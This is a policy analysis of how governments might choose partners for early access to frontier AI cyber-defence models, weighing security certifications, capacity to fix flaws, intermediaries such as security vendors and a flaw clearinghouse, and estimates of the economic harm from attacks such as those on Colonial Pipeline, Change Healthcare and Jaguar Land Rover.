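A government with a few weeks to choose partners will want to rely on certificates that firms already hold, and three American schemes are the obvious candidates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a Cybersecurity Framework for organisations of any kind. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to its contractors. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for federal agencies.

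| Scheme | Who checks | What it covers | What it misses for early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Nobody, unless the firm hires someone | Security goals for the whole organisation | It has no pass mark and no official certificate |
| CMMC Level 1 | The firm, every year | 15 basic safeguards | Too weak against capable hackers |
| CMMC Level 2 | The firm or an accredited assessor, depending on the contract | 110 requirements for sensitive unclassified information | Systems that hold no such information |
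| CMMC Level 3 | Pentagon assessors | 24 more requirements, aimed at state-backed hackers | The same systems as Level 2 |
| FedRAMP | An outside assessor, usually one the provider hires | One cloud service | The rest of the company |

The NIST framework groups its goals under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A firm using it compares its current practice with the practice it wants and works to close the gap. This is a sensible way to run a security programme, but because the firm sets its own target, a selector learns almost nothing from hearing that it "follows" the framework.

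CMMC Level 2 comes much closer to what a partner needs. It requires individual accounts, multi-factor authentication, activity logs, screening of staff before they see sensitive information, and removal of access when they leave. Level 3 adds, among other things, a round-the-clock security operations centre. But the rules protect only the Pentagon's information, and many contractors keep that information in a small, separate part of their network to reduce the cost of an assessment. A list of flaws in a commercial product would usually not count as the Pentagon's information, so a contractor could store it outside the part that the assessor examined.

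FedRAMP has a similar gap. A software company may hold an authorisation for its hosted product while the security researchers who would use the model work on laptops that no assessor has checked. A selector can ask the firm to keep the model and its findings inside the assessed system, which would make either certificate far more useful.

The schemes are less useful for judging whether a firm can fix flaws. CMMC Level 2 requires a contractor to correct flaws in its systems "in a timely manner", but the contractor sets the deadline. FedRAMP has traditionally allowed 30 days to fix high-risk flaws, 90 for moderate-risk ones and 180 for low-risk ones. Neither scheme tests whether a firm can write a fix for a product that other organisations run.

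In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American compliance schemes. The study is about how developers protect their models, but its results apply fairly well to partners. It found that schemes work worse when any of four elements is weak: capable leadership, clear requirements, verification or enforcement. One approach it describes borrows from FedRAMP: the developer submits a security plan, an outside assessor checks it, and the government authorises the developer, monitors it and can withdraw the authorisation. The study rates the security this achieves as medium, partly because firms can choose not to take part. Voluntary participation matters less for early access, since firms want to get in and a government can refuse those that won't accept an assessment.

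But an assessment can take months, and GPT-5.6 was in preview for only 12 days. A government that wants to use certificates therefore has to assess likely partners before a model arrives.

### Two hundred possible flaws

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm uses a model to find 200 possible flaws in its software over 30 days. An engineer needs four hours to check each one, so checking takes 800 hours. Half the flaws are real, and each of those takes 20 hours to repair and test, which adds 2,000 hours. If each engineer works 160 hours a month, the firm needs 17.5 engineers, or 18 in practice, to finish within a month.

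A firm with four engineers has 640 working hours a month. If they try to check every report before fixing anything, they end the month with 160 reports checked, about 80 flaws confirmed and none fixed. They also have a file of those flaws, perhaps with a working attack for each. An attacker who stole it would be much better off than before the firm got the model. Security is therefore harder for a firm that can't fix the flaws it finds.

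The engineers would do better to fix each flaw as soon as they confirm it. If *c* is the time to check a report, *p* the share of reports that are real and *f* the time to fix a real flaw, then the work per repaired flaw is

*c*/*p* + *f* = 4/0.5 + 20 = 28 hours.

Four engineers can then repair about 22 flaws in the first month. If the head start is three months and the model reports nothing new, they repair 68 of the 100 real flaws before attackers have a comparable model. The other 32 are still open at that point, so it matters a good deal whether the engineers repaired the worst ones first.

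If only a tenth of the reports are real, false alarms raise the time per repair to 60 hours, two-thirds of it spent on checking. AI can reduce the work. If the model's own tests cut checking to one hour and its draft patches cut fixing to five, the whole job takes 700 hours, a little more than four engineers have.

Some evidence suggests that checking has become easier. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the worry about validating AI reports is "probably a bit outdated". But fixing flaws still takes many people, even at a company with the best tools. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes a recent drive, involving more than 250 people, to find and fix flaws in the company's own systems with its latest cyber models. OpenAI adds that a fix recorded as complete has not necessarily been independently verified after deployment.

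In March the security firm Mandiant reported that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before patches arrived, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The average leaves out the many flaws that nobody exploits, so it exaggerates the danger of an ordinary bug, but early access is supposed to catch the flaws that attackers do exploit.

Installing fixes adds more time. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, the median time to repair flaws in firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network was 32 days, and organisations had fully repaired only about 54 percent of them. Attackers were known to be using these flaws, and the equipment was exposed to the internet, so most organisations probably take longer over less urgent repairs.

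A government can ask a candidate how many engineers it will assign, how many hours its last ten serious flaws took to fix, and how quickly its customers installed the fixes. It could also cap the number of confirmed, unrepaired flaws a partner may hold, and pause the partner's searches when the cap is reached. A four-person firm might then be an acceptable partner for a small product.

### The operators that fail both tests

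The organisations least able to defend themselves are also the least fit to hold the model, for much the same reasons. A town water utility, for example, might have old control equipment and only two IT staff, one of whom may be on holiday when an attack comes. It needs protection more than most software companies do, but it has no test network and no way to monitor a model's activity log.

Lowering the security requirements for small operators would be a mistake. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and one careless utility could expose a list of flaws in equipment that thousands of others use. But if a government only rejects these operators, firms that already have good security will become better protected and the rest will fall further behind. The remaining options all place an intermediary between the operator and the model.

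### Going through security vendors

BSA wants the partnership that selects early users to pursue both early access for organisations with a good record and broad deployment through security platforms that others already use. A vendor would hold the model, pass the stewardship and capability tests, and sell or give the results to its customers. BSA counts internationally recognised certifications among its stewardship factors but asks separately whether an applicant can limit unintended access, which is wise because a certificate can leave out a lot. It also wants the partnership to consider removing barriers such as cost.

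BSA's framework is a proposal and has no results of its own. OpenAI has built something similar, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists members including consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, and security and network companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI says partners can either build the model into a product that returns only a result, as in Anthropic's similar scheme, or have their own trained staff use the model and give the customer the outcome.

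Under this arrangement, a security company's engineers would examine the town water utility's network within limits agreed in advance, check which weaknesses an attacker could actually use, and tell the utility what to change. The utility would not need its own security team to guard the model, but it would have to be a customer of the company and carry out the advice.

OpenAI says that the safeguards "can include" identity verification, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. That is a looser promise than a government would want, because a vendor serving a thousand customers may hold unpatched flaws for all of them. TechInformed says that using managed security providers to reach hospitals, schools and water utilities shifts more of the oversight risk onto those providers. It cites a 2026 threat report by the security company Guardz, which found that abuse of the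 remote tools such providers use was the largest endpoint threat campaign. Guardz sells protection to managed providers, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but an attacker who takes over one provider's remote tools can reach many customers at once.

By September, OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company did not say how many small operators used them or how many flaws they had fixed.

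Almost everyone who recommends this route would profit from it. BSA's members sell software and security platforms, and SecurityBrief Asia sees OpenAI's programme partly as a way to get distribution through established security providers. In late August, OpenAI and more than 150 other organisations signed an open letter on cyber defence, hosted by OpenAI, asking governments to expand trusted access programmes faster and to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, told CPO Magazine that the proposal had a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in it. In the same article, another practitioner, Strand, asked why the signatories didn't provide some services free to municipalities that can't afford them, though he credited the companies that already do.

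The idea can still be sound despite these interests, since a security vendor can guard a model better than a two-person utility can. But a government that uses vendors as intermediaries should require them to serve a set number of small operators below cost, because those operators are the reason for using vendors.

### Vetted tiers of users

OpenAI also gives access directly to organisations it has vetted. Trusted Access for Cyber sets the rules for this access within a wider programme, Daybreak, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates to June 2026. OpenAI says users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI announced Trusted Access before Anthropic launched Glasswing, and CyberScoop describes the two companies as competitors in cyber defence.

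Daybreak Blue gives users OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work, such as breaking into a client's network with the client's permission. The two tiers let a government or developer match the vetting to the danger. A hospital checking its own settings can use Blue without meeting the stricter conditions for Red, which apply only to organisations that need to produce working attacks.

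Tiers make access broader than a single list does. OpenAI reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak by September. June's preview of GPT-5.6 had about 20 customers. The 2,000 figure may overstate the number of separate organisations, because one company can have several workspaces. It also measures only admissions, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for repairs.

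In September OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wants recipients to use within six months. It is giving priority to water systems, electricity operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Earlier, after attacks on American water systems, it had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. Teams used this support to review code and settings, write patches and confirm the fixes without interrupting the water supply. This is the most encouraging evidence for direct access, because it includes finished repairs at the kind of operator that usually can't make them. However, the account is OpenAI's own and doesn't give the number of utilities or patches. Because the utilities received technical help as well as the model, it also doesn't show whether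 access alone would have been enough.

OpenAI sets the price of its own access, so the $1 billion probably overstates what the offer will cost the company. Free access also speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. In the example of the 200 reports, it would do little for a firm with four engineers unless the model also did most of the checking and fixing. OpenAI seems to recognise this and has started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders and help them coordinate repairs. A meeting it held with utilities that week drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who serve more than half of the country's population, which suggests good coverage of large utilities and perhaps not much of small ones.

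In its blueprint of 21 October, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks governments to help modernise cyber defences, and names weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the problems that have lasted for decades. Making security a duty for users would give early-access partners a stronger reason to guard the model, because they could face consequences for negligence. But the duty would be useless at a small utility that has no money for staff. More public spending on cyber defence would also help a company that sells defensive AI, which is a reason to let the utilities choose what to buy.

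### Gold Eagle

A government can also share the fixes without sharing the model. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the Treasury is implementing with CISA and the Department of War, is meant to do this, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

Someone who finds a flaw reports it through VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute already ran. Software, including some AI, analyses and ranks the reports. The most important go to the institute's coordination centre, whose analysts can contact the product's maker and arrange a fix before anyone publishes the flaw. The clearinghouse is then supposed to help distribute the patch. A town water utility that receives the patch would have no model, credentials or list of other people's flaws to guard.

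Many of the findings will never enter the system. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that most researchers will keep reporting to the software's maker first. Companies may also hesitate to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer who says banks that submit flaws may be inviting lawsuits or trouble with their regulators. A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems creates a dated record of when it knew. Legal protection for prompt reports would help, as long as it didn't excuse a bank that reported a flaw and then didn't fix it.

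Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure firm Luta Security, says the coordination centre does not have the money for enough analysts to read the reports it receives. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months, which would use up most of a head start. Gold Eagle also can't order anyone to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

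The clearinghouse has to meet the same security standard as any partner. Moussouris calls a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations. A leak from Gold Eagle would be larger than most of the companies the government vets could cause. The government could reduce the danger by keeping working attacks out of the shared records and deleting the details of each flaw once a fix is widely in place.

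The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

Some of the critics have interests too. Alex Stamos, who sees "no need for the government to step in", is chief security officer of Corridor, a company that sells AI security for code. Chainguard has its own coordination project, Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have launched another, Lightwell. Stamos also makes a point that doesn't depend on his employer, which is that Congress gave this role to CISA and the administration then cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships. Rebuilding CISA might well have been quicker than preparing the Treasury to coordinate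 software repairs.

Lorenc and Moussouris both see some value in the clearinghouse. Lorenc thinks an important job for government is to tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Many industrial systems have no patch available or can't be patched while they are running. A notice identifying which remote connection to switch off may be more useful to the town water utility than access to the model that found the flaw, provided one of the utility's two computer staff is available to read it.

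## The economic harm a firm's failure would cause

When two firms can protect a model equally well and fix flaws equally fast, a government still needs to know whose failure would hurt other people more. Whether a firm runs critical infrastructure is only a rough guide to this, because a shutdown at a factory that isn't classed as critical infrastructure can put thousands of other companies in difficulty.

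### What to measure

External harm is the loss to everyone except the firm's owners. It includes the losses of customers who can't get the service, suppliers who lose orders, workers who lose wages and taxpayers who pay for a rescue. Wages the firm keeps paying to idle staff don't count, because the owners bear that cost.

"Failure" here means an interruption of the kind a cyberattack causes, usually lasting days or weeks, rather than bankruptcy. An estimate also has to state how long the interruption lasts, because harm rarely grows in proportion to time. A supplier with three weeks' cash can survive a two-week stoppage but may go bankrupt in the fourth week of a longer one.

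Revenue is a poor measure of external harm, the harm a firm's failure would cause to people other than its owners. A fashion chain may take in billions a year, but if it closes for a month, its customers can buy coats elsewhere. A fall in the share price is also a poor measure, because it mostly reflects the losses owners expect, which external harm excludes.

### The steps of an estimate

The estimator starts with what the firm would stop producing, then lists the groups outside the firm that depend on it. For each group, let *w* be the profit and fixed costs it loses per day if it has no alternative, *a* the share of its business it can place elsewhere, *D* the number of days until things are normal, and *C* the amount it makes up later. The external harm is the sum over all the groups:

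*E* = Σ [*w* × (1 − *a*) × *D* − *C*].

Suppose a company that runs refrigerated warehouses stops for 10 days (the numbers are invented). Without other warehouses, supermarkets would lose $4 million a day, but they can get 60 percent of the goods elsewhere, so they lose $16 million in total. Farms would lose $2 million a day, but they can sell a quarter of their produce elsewhere and recover $5 million when the supermarkets restock, so they lose $10 million. The external harm is $26 million. Adding up lost sales would overstate the harm, because the farms' sales are also the supermarkets' costs.

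Every input is uncertain, and too much optimism about alternatives or recovery can easily make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Three well-studied attacks illustrate the difficulty.

### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline for six days. The pipeline carries about 2.5 million barrels of fuel a day, or 45 percent of what the US East Coast uses, according to Wood Mackenzie. Claims Journal's *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High on Slow Recovery* (2021) reported that more than 15,000 filling stations had no fuel at the peak, and that 11,667 still had none on the day the company said it was fully operational again.

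On the fifth day of the disruption, Bussewitz, Amy and Calvan (2021) reported that analysts blamed the early fuel shortages mainly on panic buying. An estimate based only on the missing barrels would leave out this effect, although it is hard to predict how frightened drivers will be.

Gas prices reached a seven-year high after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, but estimating the harm requires comparing prices with what they would have been without the attack. Economists who made this comparison found a far smaller effect than the first reports suggested, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). The Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *2021 Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack* puts the average rise at about 4 cents a gallon. On all the fuel that Colonial normally carries, that would come to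 only about $4 million a day, excluding the time people spent in queues and the trips they gave up.

Other ways of moving fuel limited the damage from the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. Officials waived safety and environmental rules so that more fuel could travel by truck, ship and rail. Nashville suffered less than other cities in the region because fuel could also reach it by river, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Vanderbilt study reveals Nashville was relatively resilient after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown* (2021). A government can assess such alternatives without waiting for an attack. Chicago Booth's *Why Some Regions See Gas Price Surges After a Storm* also covers Colonial's interruptions from a leak and an explosion in 2016 and from hurricanes in 2017, and uses price data to estimate how strong each region's other transport links were.

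### Change Healthcare

In February 2024, hackers shut down Change Healthcare, which processed between a third and a half of American medical insurance claims, according to Marketplace's *February cyberattack causes chronic pain for health care industry* (2024). Hospitals kept treating patients but had trouble getting paid.

Estimates of the cost of the Change Healthcare attack differed by a factor of ten. An executive at the security company First Health Advisory estimated the disruption at $100 million a day. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare attack costing hospitals $2B a week* reported that the consultancy Kodiak Solutions, which monitors payments to more than 1,850 hospitals and 250,000 physicians, had counted $6.3 billion in delayed payments by 9 March, or roughly $300 million a day. The highest estimate, in Axios' *Health care providers losing up to $1B a day from cyberattack*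 (2024), was up to $1 billion a day.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different providers; Kodiak counted only those that reported data to it. A bigger problem is that the estimates measure cash that didn't arrive on time. The First Health Advisory executive called it "deferred revenue" in The Record's *$100 million a day?*, and later data support that description. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency* reports that Medicare revenue at 476 hospitals that received federal relief fell sharply until the end of March, then rose above the previous year's level in April and May.

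Delayed payments still cost hospitals money. If hospitals borrowed $6.3 billion for 60 days at 8 percent a year (an invented rate and period), they would pay about $83 million in interest, little more than 1 percent of the amount borrowed. But a hospital that can't borrow may be unable to pay its staff, and an estimate of harm that uses averages will miss the hospitals closest to closing. The federal relief programme paid out $3.3 billion, and only 11 percent of hospitals received any of it, according to the University of Minnesota's *Examining impact of federal relief program after major healthcare cyberattack*. More than 300 hospitals with large losses got nothing, and rural and independent hospitals were the most likely to miss out.

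### Jaguar Land Rover

A cyberattack in late August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. It appears to be the most expensive cyberattack in British history. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyber incidents, put the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations.

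The Centre estimated that each week without production cost JLR's British factories £108 million in profit and fixed costs. It assumed production recovered at a steady rate after the stoppage, from 8 October until early January. On those assumptions, the stoppage cost JLR about £540 million and the slow restart nearly £700 million more, before counting any lost production that JLR later made up. A slow recovery can therefore cost more than the outage. The Centre applied the same production assumptions to nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands of smaller ones further down the supply chain, and assumed JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. It left out JLR's foreign factories and any ransom.

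Other figures for JLR are much lower. Analysts cited by Reuters put the company's loss at around £50 million a week, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. JLR reported exceptional costs of £196 million from the incident, according to ComplexDiscovery, but that would not include the profit it lost on cars it did not build. Its overall loss before tax and exceptional items that quarter was £485 million.

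National statistics provide a rough check on the Centre's weekly figure for JLR. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that a 28.6 percent fall in vehicle output took 0.17 percentage points off GDP in September 2025. Britain produces roughly £250 billion a month, so the loss was a little over £400 million, close to what the Centre's figure implies for that month. The match is partly luck, since the closure of other vehicle plants also reduced output.

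The BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* reports that more than half of the £1.9 billion in total harm fell on JLR itself, so the external harm was less than £950 million. That is still a national loss, and it came from a firm that would not be on most infrastructure lists. A carmaker might fit into the American "critical manufacturing" sector, but it would fail a test based on functions the country can't do without, because buyers can choose another car. The availability of other cars did little to help JLR's suppliers, some of which cut pay or laid off staff. One supplier took out a personally backed loan to keep going.

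| | Colonial Pipeline | Change Healthcare | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Six days | Weeks to months | About five weeks, then a slow restart |
| Main figure | About 4 cents a gallon (Center for Homeland Defense and Security) | $6.3 billion by 9 March (Kodiak, in Becker's Hospital Review) | £1.9 billion (Cyber Monitoring Centre) |
| What it counts | Higher prices | Late payments, many of which arrived eventually | Lost profit, fixed costs and repairs, mostly JLR's own |
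| Alternatives | Trucks, ships, trains and rivers | Slow and costly workarounds | Other cars for buyers, but few quick options for suppliers |

A selector can't rank the three firms from these figures, because each figure measures something different. Better data are hard to get because, as Leiserson (2025) points out in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, victims and the firms that help them recover know most about the costs but have little reason to share what they know. He wants other countries to copy the Centre, which would at least give a government estimates made by a single method. Even the Centre's method needs checking. The Centre put the cost of attacks on the retailers M&S and the Co-op at £270 million to £440 million, while the companies cited £506 million.

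### The Basel score for banks

Bank supervisors have the best-developed official method for ranking firms by the harm their failure would cause. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks in five categories, each worth 20 percent, as the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains:

- size
- activity across borders
- connections with other financial firms
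- how hard the bank's services would be to replace
- complexity

Each category has one to four indicators, such as the value of payments a bank makes. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. They average the indicators within each category, giving two of the four replaceability indicators half weight. They then average the five category scores. A score above 130 puts a bank on the list of globally important banks, which had 29 members in 2025, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

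Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 200 for cross-border activity, 100 for connections, 800 for replaceability and 100 for complexity. The Committee caps replaceability at 500, so the bank's score is 1,200 divided by 5, or 240. Without the cap it would be 300. The Committee introduced the cap because the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody or underwriting. The cap would be a mistake for early access. Change Healthcare did so much damage because its customers couldn't replace it quickly, and a score that caps replaceability would underrate firms like it.

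Governments could measure a firm's share of a total in other sectors too, such as a water company's share of the people served in a region or a claims processor's share of all claims. Supervisors can also add a bank to the list when its score is below the cutoff, but only in exceptional cases and with documented reasons. A similar rule would suit early access, as would publishing the data. In November the Basel Committee (2025) released the sample totals and each bank's indicators so that outsiders could check the calculations.

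The categories transfer less well. Complexity and cross-border activity matter when officials have to wind up a failed bank, but they help little in measuring the harm from a five-day computer outage. The score also doesn't account for time. And a firm's share of a sector doesn't show how much the sector matters, so a garden furniture maker with a third of its market would score over 3,000. A government would have to estimate the harm from losing each service before using shares to divide that harm among firms. Banks already report 13 standard indicators, while most other industries have nothing comparable.

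The score deliberately measures the effects of a failure and ignores its likelihood. That makes sense for accidents, but an attacker may choose a firm because its failure would do great harm. According to InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting, investigators suspect Russian hackers of the JLR attack and think they may have wanted economic damage more than money. The intruders waited for months and struck just before a major launch of new car models. If that account is right, firms whose failure would badly harm others are also more likely to be attacked, and a score that ignores likelihood understates their need for early access.

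### A bank that can't send payments

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tests what a bank's failure would do to other banks. It uses 2018 records from Fedwire, the system through which American banks send one another about $2.8 trillion a day.

In the economists' main scenario, an attack stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day. The bank still receives payments, because Fedwire completes a payment when the sender requests it. The economists assume every other bank makes the payments it actually made that day, and recalculate how much each would have had in its reserve account by evening. They count a bank as impaired if its reserves end up unusually low for that bank, meaning more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

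On average, only 6 percent of institutions became impaired, but they held 38 percent of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. In the journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), that share is 31 percent. The big banks mostly pay one another, so trouble at one quickly reaches the others. An attacker who knew enough to pick the worst day could increase the damage by about 63 percent.

The impaired banks in both percentages would be short of cash by their own standards, but they wouldn't necessarily collapse, and might simply borrow from the Federal Reserve. The estimate would change if the study used a different threshold for impairment, or if the attacked bank could still send some payments. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The scenario lasts one day, and over five days the average cash shortfall grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion. If frightened banks also held back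 their own payments, the withheld payments could exceed two and a half times America's daily GDP. The study measures stress among banks, so someone would still have to estimate how many wages and bills would go unpaid.

A government that wanted to protect payments would start with the five banks, but the study also supports considering the service providers that banks share. When the economists assumed that a provider used by several large and medium-sized banks had failed, banks holding an average of 60 percent of assets became impaired. Such a provider may be much smaller than any of the five banks, and its failure is also harder to work around because many banks would be looking for a replacement at once.

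### Harm that early access would prevent

All these estimates are of the harm that an interruption would cause. What matters for selection is how much of that harm early access would prevent. It can prevent an interruption only if attackers would have used a flaw that the partner could get fixed within the head start. If *x* is the resulting reduction in the chance of an interruption, the expected harm prevented is

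*x* × *E*.

Suppose two firms each face a 4 percent chance of a serious attack in the year after a model's release, and 30 percent of such attacks would use an unrepaired flaw (all numbers are invented). An attack on the first firm would cause $5 billion of external harm, but the firm buys nearly all its software and could find and fix only 2 percent of those flaws in time. Giving it early access would prevent 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.02 × $5 billion, or $1.2 million, of expected harm. An attack on the second firm would cause $1 billion of external harm, but that firm writes its own software and could fix 25 percent of the flaws. Giving it early access would prevent $3 million of expected harm, so it is the better partner even though an attack on it would cause one-fifth as much harm.

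The three real attacks suggest that *x* can be very small. Colonial's chief executive told the Senate in 2021 that the attackers had used a stolen password for an old remote-access account with no second login check. The head of UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, told Congress in 2024 that the attackers there had also used stolen login details on a system without such a check. At JLR, the intruders reportedly got in through flaws in outdated software, so JLR needed to install any available fixes or, if the maker had stopped supporting the software, replace it. A frontier model might have pointed out any of these weaknesses, but an ordinary security audit would have too, so early access might have prevented almost none of the harm.

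Past attacks are an imperfect guide because criminals had little need for new flaws while old passwords worked. Once attackers have a model that finds flaws easily, they may use new ones much more often, which would raise *x* for firms that can repair their own code. A government can make a better guess for each candidate by asking how intruders got into the firm and its competitors in the past few years, and how many of those routes the model would have closed.

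A high estimate of the economic harm a carmaker's failure would cause others can be a reason to give the model to the suppliers of its factory software. The estimate for a supplier should include the losses its customers would pass on, as airlines and hospitals did after the CrowdStrike outage.

### Patients who wait

Some harm hardly shows up in financial losses. In March 2024 the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* covered nearly 1,000 hospitals' experience of the Change Healthcare attack. Seventy-four percent reported a direct effect on patient care, and nearly 40 percent reported that patients had trouble getting care because insurers' approvals were late. The Association represented hospitals that wanted help, and hospitals in difficulty may have been more likely to reply. The survey also doesn't show how many patients waited or how much sicker they became. Late payments can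 make up for most of the financial loss, but a delayed cancer treatment may start too late to help the patient.

Researchers know little about the long-term effects of ransomware attacks on hospitals. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reports that the National Institutes of Health has given the University of Minnesota $2.4 million for the first study of how these attacks affect rural and poorer hospitals over time. Until there are results, any estimate of the cost of delayed care would be mostly a guess.

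A purely financial ranking would place JLR far above a rural hospital, although the Cyber Monitoring Centre notes that the JLR attack, unlike earlier attacks on health care, did not endanger lives. It is better to count separately how many people would lose an urgent service and for how long, and to let a firm qualify on either measure. If a hospital that treats 300 patients a day has to turn away a third of them for two weeks, 1,400 treatments are delayed. Officials can compare this figure with another hospital's without deciding what a treatment is worth. When places run out, they still have to weigh harm to patients against financial losses, but they will have to do so openly.

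### Firms that governments already rescue

The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support JLR's suppliers. Giving JLR early access to a frontier model would add to the advantages of being too important to fail. The Basel Committee warns that a bank that expects a rescue may take more risks, and that investors may stop watching it carefully. Similarly, a firm that has neglected its software for years could get expensive help because an attack on it would harm so many others.

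Refusing a firm early access would punish the wrong people, because external harm by definition falls on people outside the firm. If taxpayers would have to pay for a rescue after an attack, they also gain from preventing one. These are reasons to grant early access even to a firm that doesn't deserve it, but they don't remove the bad incentive.

The Basel rules counter that incentive by requiring a bank with a higher score to hold more capital against losses, which gives it a reason to become less important. Early access alone would instead reward firms for being hard to replace. A government could partly offset this by asking more of the partners whose failure would do the most harm. It could require a claims processor to help customers set up a second way to file claims, or a carmaker to replace unsupported software by a fixed date. These measures would also have reduced the damage at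 Change Healthcare and JLR, probably by more than early access to a model would have.

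## Combining the criteria into a list

A government that has judged every candidate on the four criteria still has to decide whom to admit. It could set gates, which are minimums every partner must meet. It could give each candidate a weighted score and admit those with the highest scores. Or it could estimate each candidate's net benefit, which is the harm that early access would prevent minus the harm it might cause through a leak. Given the same evidence, a government could admit different firms depending on which method it uses.

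### Six hypothetical candidates

Suppose six organisations apply and receive these hypothetical scores out of 5. "Security" stands for the whole third criterion, which covers both guarding the model and acting on what it finds.

| Candidate | Infrastructure | Stack | Security | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processor | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Software vendor | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
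| Hospital group | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Car maker | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Open-source foundation | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Grid operator | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

### Gates

If the government requires at least 3 for both infrastructure and security, only the payment processor and the software vendor get in.

Gates are quick to apply, and they stop a candidate from making up for bad security with some other strength. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for deciding which defenders should get powerful AI cyber tools, first requires moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way of overseeing how staff use the model, and a record of resolving incidents. It then compares the candidates that pass these gates by how critical and how capable they are.

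The security gate works as intended in the example, but the infrastructure gate excludes the open-source foundation, whose code many operators run. A better rule would admit the foundation by requiring a score of 3 for security and 3 for either infrastructure or stack control. Even well-chosen gates don't rank the candidates that pass. If 500 firms pass and the government wants 100 partners, it needs another rule to choose among them.

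### A weighted score

With equal weights, the software vendor comes first with 18 points, followed by the payment processor with 17 and the grid operator with 14. But slightly different weights can change the order. If infrastructure counts double, the processor overtakes the vendor by 22 points to 21, and the hospital group, which has the worst security of the six, passes the foundation by 14 to 13.

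*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British Treasury's manual on appraising policies, says that this method of simple scoring and weighting does not comply with the manual. The supplement recommends "swing weights", which depend on how much the options differ on a criterion as well as on how important the criterion is. For example, a family buying a car may care a great deal about safety, but should give it little weight if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe. Likewise, security should count heavily among the six candidates, whose security scores range from 1 to 5, and much less among firms that have all passed a strict security gate.

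The Australian Capital Territory Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach* advises against using any numerical weights and suggests using words to rank the criteria by importance.

*MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* argues that scores give officials a structured way to compare outcomes that are hard to capture in a single measure, such as effects on public health, instead of relying on intuition or politics.

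But a score has no natural cutoff. The grid operator's 14 points rank it above the foundation, but they don't show whether either should get the model. ACT Treasury notes that project teams have difficulty weighing the scale of benefits against costs in this kind of analysis. Governments need that comparison to decide how many partners should get early access.

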